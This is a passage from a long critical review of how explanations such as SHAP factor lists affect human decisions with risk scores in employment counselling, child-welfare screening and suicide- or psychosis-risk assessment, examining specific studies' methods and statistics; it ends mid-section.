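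One weakness of this inference is that counsellors can only lower a high rating and only raise a low one. Even if they overrode ratings at random, anything that pushed the model's ratings up would predict downward overrides, and counsellors would appear to disagree with the model about it. The 2022 paper contains a possible example. Receiving the social integration subsidy, a welfare payment, was the strongest predictor of a high final rating from counsellors, but it was also among the characteristics that led them to lower the model's rating. Counsellors can hardly have thought the subsidy was a good sign. They may have thought it was a bad sign that the model weighted too heavily, or the limits of the scale may have produced the pattern.

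The limits of the scale probably don't explain the result for college education. If they did, the subsidy should have been the stronger predictor of downward overrides, because in the 2024 analysis it raised the model's ratings far more than college education did (1.163 against 0.127). But the subsidy wasn't among the listed predictors. It seems likely that counsellors really disagreed with the model about graduates, though the regression pools all the control counsellors, some of whom may have agreed with the model.

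### The loss of accuracy

The main analysis covers the 5,728 cases in which the model gave a high rating. It counts the counsellor's final rating as correct if they kept the high rating and the person became long-term unemployed, or if they lowered it and the person did not. The regression is

$$\text{Correct} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 E + \gamma_2 C + \gamma_3 EC + \gamma_4\,\text{Score} + \text{quarter} + \varepsilon$$

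E is 1 if the counsellor saw SHAP factors, and C is 1 if college education was on the list of factors. For control cases, where the counsellor saw no list, C is 1 if college education would have been on it. The regression can therefore compare graduates' cases with similar graduates' cases. It also adjusts for the model's risk score and the quarter in which the person registered.

Seeing the list of SHAP factors lowered counsellors' accuracy by 3.5 percentage points (standard error 1.5) when the list did not include college education. When it did, accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points (standard error 3.0), for a total drop of 13.9 points, or about 14 more wrong ratings per 100 such cases.

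These figures combine over-reliance (keeping wrong high ratings) with under-reliance (lowering correct ones), and Wan and colleagues don't report how much each contributed. Counsellors also gave no rating before seeing the model's, so nobody can calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

A second regression separates the ratings that counsellors kept from those they lowered. The summed coefficients below give the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from control counsellors who kept a high rating when college education would not have been listed.

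| Counsellor's choice | College education on the list | Without SHAP | With SHAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating | No | 0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Kept the high rating | Yes | −0.9 | −8.2 | −7.3 |
| Lowered it | No | −43.3 | −41.0 | +2.3 |
| Lowered it | Yes | −16.5 | −35.7 | −19.2 |

Lowering a high rating was usually a mistake. In the control group, when college education would not have been on the list of factors, counsellors' decisions to lower a high rating were right less often than their decisions to keep one, by 43 percentage points. For lowering to be right even half the time, keeping would have to be right more than 93% of the time, which is implausible for predictions of this kind.

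For cases with college education on the list, the ratings that the control group lowered were about 27 points more accurate than the other ratings they lowered, while the ratings they kept were about as accurate as usual. Counsellors without SHAP were apparently quite good at spotting graduates whom the model had rated too high. Among counsellors with SHAP, the advantage shrank to about 5 points.

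The counsellors' belief in favour of graduates therefore seems to have contained some useful information, and they used it better when the screen did not mention college education. This makes it hard to explain the result as prejudice getting in the way of a better model. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict between counsellor and model could improve decisions if the counsellor knows something the model doesn't. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders do appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects.

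The split between kept and lowered ratings needs caution, however, because SHAP may have changed which ratings counsellors chose to lower. Suppose control counsellors lower 10 ratings and are right about 6. Counsellors with SHAP lower the same 10 plus 10 that are more doubtful, and are right about only 2 of the extra 10. The accuracy of lowered ratings drops from 60% to 40%, even though the second group judged the original 10 cases just as well. More overriding and worse judgement of the same cases would call for different remedies, and the published coefficients are not enough to distinguish them. The 13.9-point loss does not have this problem, because it covers every high rating, whether the counsellor kept or lowered it.

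### Confidence when the list conflicts with a belief

Including college education in the list also raised counsellors' confidence by 0.17 points on the five-point scale when they kept the high rating, and lowered it by 0.16 points when they changed the rating. Wan and colleagues suggest that the factor cleared up confusion for counsellors who accepted the rating and made the disagreement more obvious to those who didn't.

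Confidence fell among counsellors who changed the rating, which was in the right direction because those ratings had become much less accurate. But counsellors who kept the rating grew more confident even though their accuracy was, if anything, lower. The part of that drop in accuracy specific to college education (4.9 points) was not statistically significant. A manager who used stated confidence to decide which ratings to double-check would have missed some of the loss in accuracy. Here too, counsellors who kept a rating after seeing the list may have been dealing with different cases from those who kept one without it.

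### Confidence when the list matches a belief

The 2022 paper covers the opposite case, where the list repeats what counsellors already think. Wan and colleagues expected confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting one's existing beliefs. They again used LASSO to find the characteristics that mattered most to counsellors, then counted how many appeared among the six SHAP factors.

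One version of the analysis used the seven characteristics that best predicted the final rating, including age, the social integration subsidy and past long-term unemployment. It compared cases that had at least four matches to cases that had none. The other version used the characteristics that predicted overrides and compared cases that had at least two matches to cases that had none. It did this separately for ratings that counsellors raised and ratings that they lowered. The table gives the average confidence implied by the regressions.

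| Cases | Matching factors | Without SHAP | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| All ratings | Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |
| Ratings that counsellors raised | None | 3.81 | 3.73 |
| Ratings that counsellors raised | Two or more | 3.61 | 3.79 |
| Ratings that counsellors lowered | None | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| Ratings that counsellors lowered | Two or more | 3.78 | 3.76 |

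When the factors matched, confidence was higher with SHAP by 0.28 points for all ratings, 0.27 for raised ratings and 0.10 for lowered ratings. The evidence for lowered ratings is weak because the regression result was significant only at the 10% level.

Confirmation bias is only part of the explanation. Across all ratings, a list with four or more matches increased confidence by just 0.03 points compared with showing no list, whereas a list with no matches lowered it by 0.25. Unfamiliar factors seem to have unsettled counsellors more than familiar ones reassured them. A matching list produced a clear increase, of 0.18 points, only for raised ratings.

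The researchers call the relative increase in confidence unwarranted, but the 2022 paper does not examine whether the ratings were right. Their practical worry is still reasonable. If two jobseekers have equally high ratings and the service has one training place, the counsellor may give it to the person whose list looks more familiar.

The two papers also classify some cases in opposite ways. The 2022 paper lists college education among the characteristics that lead counsellors to lower ratings. If the model gave a graduate a high rating, SHAP listed college education as a reason and the counsellor lowered the rating, the 2022 method would count it as a match between counsellor and model. The 2024 method would count it as a conflict, because the model and the counsellor drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. Counting shared factors is therefore a crude way to measure agreement. The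 2022 paper found slightly higher relative confidence in its matching cases, and the 2024 paper found lower confidence in its conflicting ones. Both results could be true, because the 2022 analysis required at least two matches and also covered medium ratings, where the list includes factors that lower the risk.

### How much can six job centres show?

The researchers randomised whole centres because technical limitations prevented them from randomising individual counsellors or jobseekers. The experiment therefore has only six randomised units, and any other difference between the three SHAP centres and the other three could look like an effect of SHAP.

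The smallest centre had 3,743 registrations during the experiment and the largest had 13,139. The largest was in the control group and accounted for 62% of that group's registrations, so an unusual local labour market there could have shifted the comparison. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups of counsellors in age, education, tenure or gender, but they did find a difference in the number of candidates each counsellor saw per month, which could affect how much time a counsellor had for each case.

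Cases from the same centre or counsellor tend to resemble one another, and the standard errors probably don't account for this. Neither paper mentions adjusting for it, and the standard errors in the accuracy regression are about the size one would expect if all 5,728 cases were treated as independent.

The adjustment could be large. With equal groups, the usual formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups. There were about 955 high ratings per centre. If only 1% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between centres, the variance would be multiplied by about 10.5 and the standard error by about 3.2. The standard error of the 3.5-point loss would then be nearly 5 points, so the true loss could easily be zero.

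The estimate of the additional 10.4-point loss is more reliable. It is based on comparing the effect of SHAP in cases with and without college education on the list, so differences between centres in how well they rate everyone cancel out. It could still be biased if graduates are more predictable at some centres than at others, for example because a large employer of graduates closed in one town. The estimate is about 3.5 times its reported standard error. It would no longer be statistically significant at the usual threshold if the true standard error were about 1.8 times the reported one, which is quite possible with three centres on each side.

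For the confidence results, the 2022 paper also used a randomisation test, which compares the actual result with those from random reshuffling. But the researchers reshuffled individual observations, although they had assigned SHAP to whole centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if the real assignment had produced the most extreme result of the 20, the p-value would be 0.05, or 0.10 if the test counted equally extreme results in the other direction. No test that matches how SHAP was assigned could reach the 0.01 level that the paper reports for several of its findings.

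Wan and colleagues argue that differences between centres are very unlikely to explain their results, because the effect on confidence grew with the difference in the number of matching factors. For all ratings, the effect of four or more matches was 0.03 points compared with two or fewer, 0.08 compared with one or none, and 0.28 compared with none. This pattern rules out a constant difference between centres, but it could also arise if counsellors at some centres were less comfortable with unusual jobseekers.

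### Choosing the conflict after seeing the data

The researchers chose college education as the point of conflict only after analysing the control group's overrides, and they then used the same group to estimate the loss of accuracy. This does not obviously bias the result in one direction, because they chose it for how often counsellors overrode those ratings, not for how accurate the overrides were. But the 95 inputs allowed many possible conflicts, and a pattern found in one set of data should be tested on another. The researchers could have identified the conflict in one part of the control group and measured accuracy in the rest.

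It would also help to run the same regression on a factor that counsellors and the model agreed on, such as being over 56. If accuracy fell just as much when that factor was listed, conflict with a prior belief could not explain the loss. Wan and colleagues report no such comparison, so their evidence that conflict caused the loss is weaker than their evidence that the loss occurred.

### Outcomes that changed after the rating

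The twelve months after registration included part of the Covid-19 pandemic for everyone who registered during the experiment. Final ratings of people registered in the first half of 2020 were about 8 points more accurate than those from late 2019, as one would expect if the pandemic kept more high-risk people out of work. A counsellor who lowered a graduate's rating in February 2020 may have made a sensible judgement that would have been right in a normal year. The regression adjusts for the quarter, but not for differences in how hard the pandemic hit each centre's area. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion about decision quality to the period of the experiment.

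The counsellors' own work may also have changed the outcomes. Suppose a counsellor keeps the high ratings of 100 people, 60 of whom would become long-term unemployed without extra help. If the counsellor's support helps 6 of those 60 find work soon enough to avoid this, the measured accuracy of the ratings falls from 60% to 54%. So if SHAP helped counsellors choose better support, it could lower their measured accuracy while helping jobseekers. And if a counsellor lowered someone's rating, and that person then received less help and stayed unemployed, the lower rating would look like a bad prediction even though it had partly caused the outcome.

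This probably doesn't explain a 19-point drop in the accuracy of lowered ratings, because support would have to be very effective and differ sharply between the groups.

### Counsellors' own accounts

Counsellors know some things that are not in the model's data. For an earlier project with Portugal's national employment institute, described in *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues interviewed career counsellors. The counsellors said that a person's apparent interest or motivation weighed heavily in their decisions. The institute's records had no measure of motivation, so the researchers used people's reasons for leaving the register as a stand-in.

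A SHAP list can't show a factor that the model never received. Wan and colleagues think the list drew counsellors' attention to college education and away from other relevant information. Counsellors might then have overlooked something like motivation, which would fit the control group's better record with graduates. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure what counsellors paid attention to.

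The researchers wanted to add explanations because, as the same interviews show, some counsellors did not understand the existing risk report and ignored it when they drew up a jobseeker's plan. To address this, the project used a dashboard that showed factors raising the risk in red and factors lowering it in green. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, studied how counsellors at a public employment service perceived and used such a score. They framed the problem in terms of how attached counsellors remain to a decision and how far they detach themselves from it, and concluded that the promise of data-driven decisions was complicated to put into practice there.

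Encouraging counsellors to engage with a score may create a new problem if they respond by second-guessing it. MIT Sloan describes a study of staff who allocated products with the help of algorithms. When an algorithm whose rules they could follow made a recommendation that seemed counterintuitive, staff tried to troubleshoot it. They often made up stories about how its inputs led to its outputs, and accepted fewer of its suggestions as a result. The counsellors may have done something similar with college education, but Wan and colleagues would need to report how often each group overrode the model to show this.

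### Proposals for better communication

Wan and colleagues end the 2024 paper with four proposals. Counsellors should understand what the model's predictions are based on, including how developers trained it and why college education might go with higher risk. The system should take account of what counsellors believe, since information now flows only from the model to the counsellor. Counsellor and system should be able to negotiate by comparing evidence and levels of confidence. They should also share a reality, meaning that counsellors should learn when they or the model were wrong. During the experiment, counsellors received no feedback on the accuracy of their ratings.

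The researchers tested none of these ideas. The first is harder than it sounds because a SHAP share is not a cause. Counsellors can't learn from the list why graduates might stay unemployed longer, so somebody would have to investigate that separately.

Feedback is the most practical proposal. The service already records who stays unemployed, so it could show counsellors how often the ratings they lowered turned out to be right, separately for graduates and others. The results would arrive at least a year late and would partly reflect the help people received. Even so, counsellors in the control group could have learned from them that their overrides were much more reliable for cases like the graduates' than for the rest, which they could not have learned from any list of SHAP factors.

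## Child welfare screeners and the score from 1 to 20

When a teacher, doctor or neighbour in the United States reports a child to a child protection hotline, screeners decide whether to send an investigator to the family (screening the report in) or only record the report (screening it out). An abused child can be left in danger if the report is screened out, but screening it in can cause a blameless family lasting distress. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues watched teams of screeners at work in a Colorado county. The teams spent five to ten minutes on each report, mostly on the details of the case, with only a minute or two spent discussing what to do.

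### What the score predicts

Colorado screeners can consult a model that gives each child on a report a score from 1 to 20, representing the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the model as a logistic regression, trained on about 500,000 past records, that uses LASSO to select from several hundred inputs. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection. The model's AUC is 0.76.

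The risk of removal rises very unevenly with the score. It is below 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, and 48% at a score of 20. Slightly more than half of the children with the top score are therefore not removed from their homes.

The model also doesn't use the contents of the report that the screeners are discussing, because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers it runs on. A child with no history can get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A long history can give another child a high score when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. In both cases, the score can be a good prediction but a poor guide to whether anyone should visit the family.

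### What screeners asked for

Zytek and colleagues first showed the score alone to 19 screeners and supervisors, who worked in three teams and discussed seven to nine past reports each. One team was surprised by how low a score was but did not reconsider its decision. Another said a high score had made it look at the family's history again. The teams also had trouble working out what the score meant, and worried that colleagues might look at the number and stop thinking. One team wished it knew "how we got to the score".

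In interviews, the screeners said they wanted to know why the model had made its prediction and how much each factor mattered. Some also wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The researchers designed five displays in response and called the tool Sibyl. Thirteen screeners then tried it on up to seven reports each, which produced 73 case analyses. After every report they chose screen-in or screen-out, rated their trust in the prediction and marked which displays had helped.

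| Display | What it showed | Screeners' comments on the design | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | Each factor's SHAP share in this child's score | The most interesting display; should put risk and protective factors side by side | 91.8% |
| Factor Distributions | Factor values and removal rates among past children with a given score | Too much to read during a decision; possibly useful in training | 20.5% |
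| Sandbox | The new score if some factors were different | Could look like advice; possibly useful to supervisors | 16.4% |
| Factor Importance | How much the model relies on each factor overall | Too much to read during a decision; possibly useful in training | 0% |
| Similar Cases | Timelines of past children with similar factor values | Could bias decisions | Not tested |

Screeners favoured the list of factor contributions in 67 of the 73 analyses, far more often than any other explanation. It suited the way they already worked, since they spent much of each discussion weighing risk factors against protective ones. But it was also the page that opened by default, and screeners with a few minutes per case may never have looked properly at the others. Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience also tried the tool, and they called the list helpful in 90.7% of their analyses.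 One of them admitted to having no idea what was going on in a case and deferring to the model completely. If the list is just as popular with people who cannot judge a case, its popularity is weak evidence that it improves judgement.

### A simple model with confusing reasons

The model behind Sibyl was a regression, so the SHAP calculation was close to the simple one for linear models. The screeners still found some of the results baffling. One could not imagine why two parents' missing dates of birth were listed as strongly protective. Perhaps the agency leaves such fields blank for parents it has hardly dealt with, and those families rarely lose their children. The list would then describe the model accurately without helping the screener understand what keeps this child safe.

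The child's age caused a different problem because the model used it both in years and as a set of yes/no inputs for age bands. A single fact therefore took up several lines, some of which seemed to contradict each other. Zytek and colleagues merged these lines by adding their shares together. They also cut the default list from more than 400 factors to ten and replaced entries such as "child has siblings: false" with plain statements. They concluded that understandable inputs may matter more to screeners than a simple model. This complicates Räz's case for readable models, because a caseworker who can follow every step of a regression may still not know how to interpret a blank date of birth.

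Zytek and colleagues also suspected that the order of the list could affect decisions, because people give too much weight to whatever is most memorable. A list that opens with protective factors might lead to fewer investigations than the same list in reverse. They did not test this, but an agency could do so cheaply.

### Why the what-if display worried screeners

In the Sandbox, a screener could change up to four factors and see the new score. Some screeners had asked for something like this, but after seeing the design they worried that colleagues would take it as a recommendation or as a picture of what causes abuse. Their worry was well founded, since one participant in the later study named benefits among the risk factors that had made the score believable. In the records, benefits may only go along with poverty and closer contact with the authorities, and taking them away from the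 family is unlikely to protect anyone. But if removing benefits in the Sandbox lowers a child's score, a screener could conclude that benefits endanger the child.

This mistake is easy to make because using the display resembles running an experiment. The user changes one thing and watches the result, as people ordinarily do to learn about causes, but here only the model's output changes. The test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended shows how the model behaves, while the screeners mostly wanted to know about the child. They did see some value in the display for supervisors who review predictions afterwards, when nobody is about to act on the result.

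### Trust followed agreement

The screeners also explained what made them trust each prediction more or less. They gave 41 usable answers for cases where they trusted the prediction at least moderately. The most common reason, given in 10 answers, was that the score agreed with their own intuition. In three more, the screeners said the explanation agreed with it. Zytek and colleagues conclude that agreement raised trust the most. But three categories about the list of factors (general comments, particular factors, and the number of factors) total 21 answers, so the ranking depends on how the answers are grouped.

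The 12 usable answers from cases with little or no trust were more varied. In three, screeners mentioned a key fact the model had not used, and in three they said the score seemed wrong. In the others, they thought the model had weighted factors badly, or they found the information confusing or wanted more of it.

It makes sense that agreement mattered so much, because the screeners' own opinion was the only standard they had. They analysed each report themselves and used the model as an extra check, with no time to investigate its quality and no way to check on the spot whether a score was right. But a screener who trusts the score only when it matches their opinion will rarely use it to correct a mistake. Like the invented reviewer with 100 cases, such a screener can be described by two measures, and relative self-reliance would be high and relative AI reliance low. The screeners did say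 that the score had affected their decision a lot or a great deal in only 15.6% of analyses, compared with 46.4% for the participants without screening experience.

The list of factors could help here by giving a sceptical screener a reason to think again, but Sibyl can't show whether it did. Every participant had the explanations, so there was no comparison group with only the score. The case descriptions were real, with the names changed, but the factor values were synthetic and had no real outcomes attached, so the researchers could not measure whether any decision was right. One participant noticed discrepancies between the report and the tool. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the risk model, also co-wrote Sibyl, and screeners may have been polite about the tool because its designers were asking for their opinion. The study is good evidence of what screeners want to see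 and what confuses them, but it doesn't show whether children would be any safer.

### A randomised trial of the score without reasons

Grimon and Mills studied a tool used in Colorado and measured what happened to children. The tool's screen showed a score for each child on the report, with the household's highest score in large type, and a small chart of the removal rate at each score. Workers knew what kinds of information the model used and what it predicted, but nothing on the screen explained why a particular score was high or low. Grimon and Mills do not name the county, so it may or may not be the one where Zytek and colleagues worked.

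The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. It randomly assigned households to one of two groups, and a family kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. In both groups, a team member read the new report aloud and then looked the family up in the tool, which showed scores for only one group. Teams could ignore the scores, but their notes recorded them in 73% of the cases where they were available.

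To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. Children in the score group had 21% fewer injury admissions, a drop of about 34 per 1,000 children from an average of 166. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of children in the worst 1% of that index fell by 60%. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, which suggests that families were not simply avoiding hospitals.

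The evidence is promising but not overwhelming. The injury result has a p-value of 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the index result is only just below it at 0.046. Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results. They also did not register the analysis of the worst 1%. The organisation running the tool made mistakes with the randomisation. Grimon and Mills had to drop 238 children whose assignment it had overwritten, and 80 children in the control group later switched to having scores. Under an extreme assumption about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 and its p-value rises to 0.101. But all six outcomes moved in the same direction, and it would be surprising if the errors explained that.

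### Different children, not more investigations

Workers investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The improvement seems to have come from choosing better among children with similar scores.

Grimon and Mills found that, among children whom workers screened out, those in the score group fared better than those in the control group by 0.06 standard deviations on the harm index (significant only at the 10% level). These families got no investigation, so the likely reason is that workers screened out safer children in the score group. Among the children whom workers screened in, investigators found an existing injury in about 11% of the score group and 6% of the control group.

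If 70% of children were screened out and their average harm was 0.06 lower, a rough calculation implies that an overall reduction of 0.05 requires average harm among the screened-in children to be lower too, by about 0.03. Yet workers with the score were screening in children who were in greater danger. The most likely explanation is that the investigations protected some of them, though the estimates are too imprecise to prove it.

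Low scores may also have changed decisions. Without the tool, workers were far more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, this gap almost disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and the researchers found no significant change in the version of the analysis they had registered in advance.

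Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, this would have done no better than workers who had the score. Grimon and Mills think it helped that workers had information the model lacked and knew they had it.

### What the discussion notes suggest

If workers weren't following the scores, the scores must have helped in some other way, so Grimon and Mills searched the teams' notes for what had changed. Notes written with the score available were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (up from 59.2%) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate" (up from 65.1%). The reduction in harm was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the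 team talked for at least 15 minutes.

The researchers' explanation is that the score summed up a long and disorganised history, so the team was freer to think about how the new report fitted into it. This is plausible, but the evidence from the notes is weak because the differences are small and the researchers chose the word lists with these explanations in mind. The tool also listed a score for each child, which could have prompted the note-taker to write about siblings without changing how anyone thought.

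The number itself may not have been necessary, because Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to consider the family's history. Opening the tool was not enough, since the control group did that too. Some teams in the score group also opened it but found the score temporarily unavailable, and their cases turned out much like the control group's. But nobody tested a screen with a simple written reminder.

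The trial therefore shows that a tool can probably improve decisions and outcomes without explaining its scores. It did not test whether explanations would add anything, because no group saw them. A list of factors might have helped workers see which part of a family's history had produced a score of 17. It might also have kept them talking about that history when they should have been discussing the new report, much as the SHAP list may have distracted employment counsellors from what they knew about graduates. To find out, an agency would need a very large trial comparing the score alone with the score plus reasons. With 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills could only just detect the effect of the whole tool, and detecting an effect half that size would take roughly four times as many children.

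### When the Allegheny score was wrong

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a similar tool in August 2016. Because of a software fault, some database queries returned zero instead of a family's real history, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. This accidentally created a test of whether reviewers follow wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with what call workers had seen and decided. It covers 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

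The county's tool put more pressure on workers than Colorado's. If a child's score for the risk of removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

Workers often went against scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. When the correct score should have triggered a mandatory screen-in, they screened in reports at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

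Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in for investigation 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Some of the mislabelled reports may have deserved investigation anyway, because a family with a correct score of 17 is still high risk. Needing a supervisor's approval probably also discouraged some overrides.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers succeeded partly because they could still hear what the caller said and open the county's records themselves. The records contained the correct history even when the tool had received zeros. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records.

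Workers could have produced this pattern without noticing a fault, by ignoring the score and judging reports from the call and the records. Their decisions moved closer to the scores after the launch, however, which shows that workers as a group did not ignore them. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%. But in any single case, nobody can tell whether a worker spotted an error or ignored the score.

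The corrected score is also only another prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly address this by looking at what happened after investigations. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the workers' choices, although the staff who opened the cases worked for the same agency and may have relied on the same records.

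### Would a list of reasons have exposed the fault?

The Allegheny tool showed a score and no factors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation might have exposed the fault or made it harder to catch. Suppose a family has six past referrals, but the faulty query returns zero and the screen shows 12 instead of 18. A list of factors would include "no past referrals" as a reason for the low score, which would be faithful to the model's calculation but false about the family. A worker who had just read the file would notice the error, but one in a hurry might take the list as a summary of the file and never open it.

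In both places, the safeguard is that reviewers have information the model lacks. Colorado workers knew about the new report, which the model never received. Allegheny workers could also look up the correct facts when the model had received wrong ones. Looking them up doesn't help if the record itself is wrong, for example because somebody filed an old referral under another family's name. The worker and the model would then make the same mistake.

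Correcting wrong scores also depends on screeners continuing to read the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the launch, who have never worked without a score, would correct it as well as their colleagues did. An agency could find out by having new staff record a provisional decision before they see the score. This would give them practice at reading the file and show how often they changed their decision after seeing the score.

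## Suicide-risk flags shown to clinicians and crisis-line counsellors

Mental health clinicians want reasons for a flag as much as the child welfare screeners did. In 2020 Lily Brown of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues published an online survey of 139 clinicians about suicide-risk flags in patients' electronic records. More than 94% wanted to know which features had produced a flag, and more than 88% said that knowing them would influence treatment, according to Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning greatly influence clinical decision-making*.

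### Which reasons clinicians would act on

The clinicians said that increased thoughts of suicide would change their decisions more than the patient's age or physical health would. This makes sense for treatment, since a clinician can address suicidal thoughts but can't change a patient's age.

It makes less sense as a way of judging the flag. A clinician who is worried about a patient will usually ask about suicidal thoughts anyway, so a flag based on them may add little. A flag based on age and a chronic illness could tell the clinician something new, but the survey suggests that clinicians would give those reasons less weight. Listing the features might therefore lead clinicians to reject some of the most useful flags, and to accept a false one because it is based on an old note about suicidal thoughts. The survey covered only what clinicians said they would do, so it can't show whether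 this happens.

Brown and colleagues also warn that the features behind a flag may have no causal relation to suicide, which would make them poor targets for treatment. This matters because almost nine in ten clinicians expect the features to influence treatment.

Clinicians said they were most likely to respond to a flag with a safety or crisis response plan, which sets out what the patient will do and whom they will contact in a crisis. But 21% said they would complete a no-suicide contract, in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. There is little evidence that these contracts work, and explaining the flag better would not make them more effective.

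The clinicians overwhelmingly preferred an algorithm that misses nobody. Brown told Healio that such an algorithm would produce so many flags that clinicians might start ignoring them. She also thought they might ignore a flag they did not understand. However, child welfare teams in the Colorado trial seem to have made better decisions with a score that came without reasons. But those teams looked up each family's score as part of a group discussion, whereas a clinician can close a flag in the middle of a busy appointment.

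De Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals*, start from a similar worry that professionals will mistrust a system for detecting suicidal ideation if they can't see how it works. More trust would be an improvement only if the system were trustworthy.

### Turning SHAP output into clinical language

Clinicians who ask for reasons may not want a standard SHAP chart. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to design alternatives for a related problem, identifying young people at high risk of psychosis from interview transcripts.

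The system first splits an interview transcript into segments, one for each of up to 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt. The language model Mistral-7B rewrites each segment as a third-person summary. A smaller language model from the BERT family then classifies each summary as high risk or healthy, and the majority label becomes the result for the whole interview. SHAP divides the classifier's output among the words of the summaries.

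The usual displays are a bar chart of the most influential words and the text with those words highlighted. For the new displays, the researchers averaged the shares within each symptom area, picked the sentence with the highest average share, or had another language model write a short narrative with a quotation from the interview. They asked 28 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants to rate how interpretable each display was on a scale from 1 to 5.

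| Display | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Narrative about one symptom | 4.08 |
| Narratives about several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |

The differences among the four highest-rated displays were not statistically significant, so the experts liked a single selected sentence about as much as any display that included a generated narrative. This matters because an automatic check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted the source. If each narrative contained three statements and the errors were independent, about 19% of narratives would include at least one contradiction.

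Selecting a sentence avoids these errors, but the sentence still comes from Mistral's summary rather than from the interview. If the summary omits a remark, the classifier never receives it, so SHAP can't assign it a share of the prediction. A clinician who doubts a highlighted sentence would have to check the transcript.

The questionnaire was not neutral either. Before choosing which style of communication they preferred, the experts read that the system was over 90% accurate and that this was "very exciting". Accuracy was about 91%, but 84% of the transcripts came from people at high risk, so labelling everyone high risk would have been about 84% accurate. The results for one of the classifiers are a better sign of progress. Segmenting and summarising the interviews raised the share of healthy participants it identified correctly from 40% to 81%, while the share of high-risk participants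 it caught fell only from 96% to 93%. The experts' ratings don't show whether any of the displays would help a clinician notice the remaining errors.

### Combining four attribution methods by vote

A crisis counsellor already has the conversation on the screen and mainly needs to know which parts of it raised the risk score. In *Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support*, Munz, Segal and colleagues (2026) therefore highlight whole messages from the help-seeker and link them to clinical risk factors. They applied the system to thousands of Hebrew hotline chats and to English posts on Reddit.

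Four attribution methods select the messages. SHAP and LIME compare the model's outputs for altered versions of the chat. Integrated Gradients changes a neutral input into the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part over those steps. The fourth method, embedding-shift relevance, presumably measures how much the chat's embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text) changes when a message is removed.

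These methods can produce different rankings, so the researchers combine them with a Borda count, a voting rule in which each method awards points according to rank. With five messages, a method's top choice gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and the last gets none. The message with the most points overall comes first. In this invented chat, each number is the points that one method gives to one message:

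| Message | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Embedding shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody would miss me" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| "I've written the letters" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| "I failed my exam" | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| "Are you there?" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| "Hi" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Three of the four methods rank the letters first, but "Nobody would miss me" wins because Integrated Gradients ranks the letters last, even behind "Hi". If the system had removed "Hi" and "Are you there?" before the vote, the letters would have won by 6 points to 5. A counsellor who sees only the top message would get a different reason depending on whether the system counted those two messages. An operator can prevent this particular problem by leaving routine messages out of the ranking.

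Voting limits the effect of an error made by only one method, but it cannot correct an error that several methods share. SHAP and LIME both depend on the model's outputs for chats with parts missing. If the model behaves strangely on those chats, both methods may pick the same wrong message, and together they cast half the votes.

### Sufficiency and completeness

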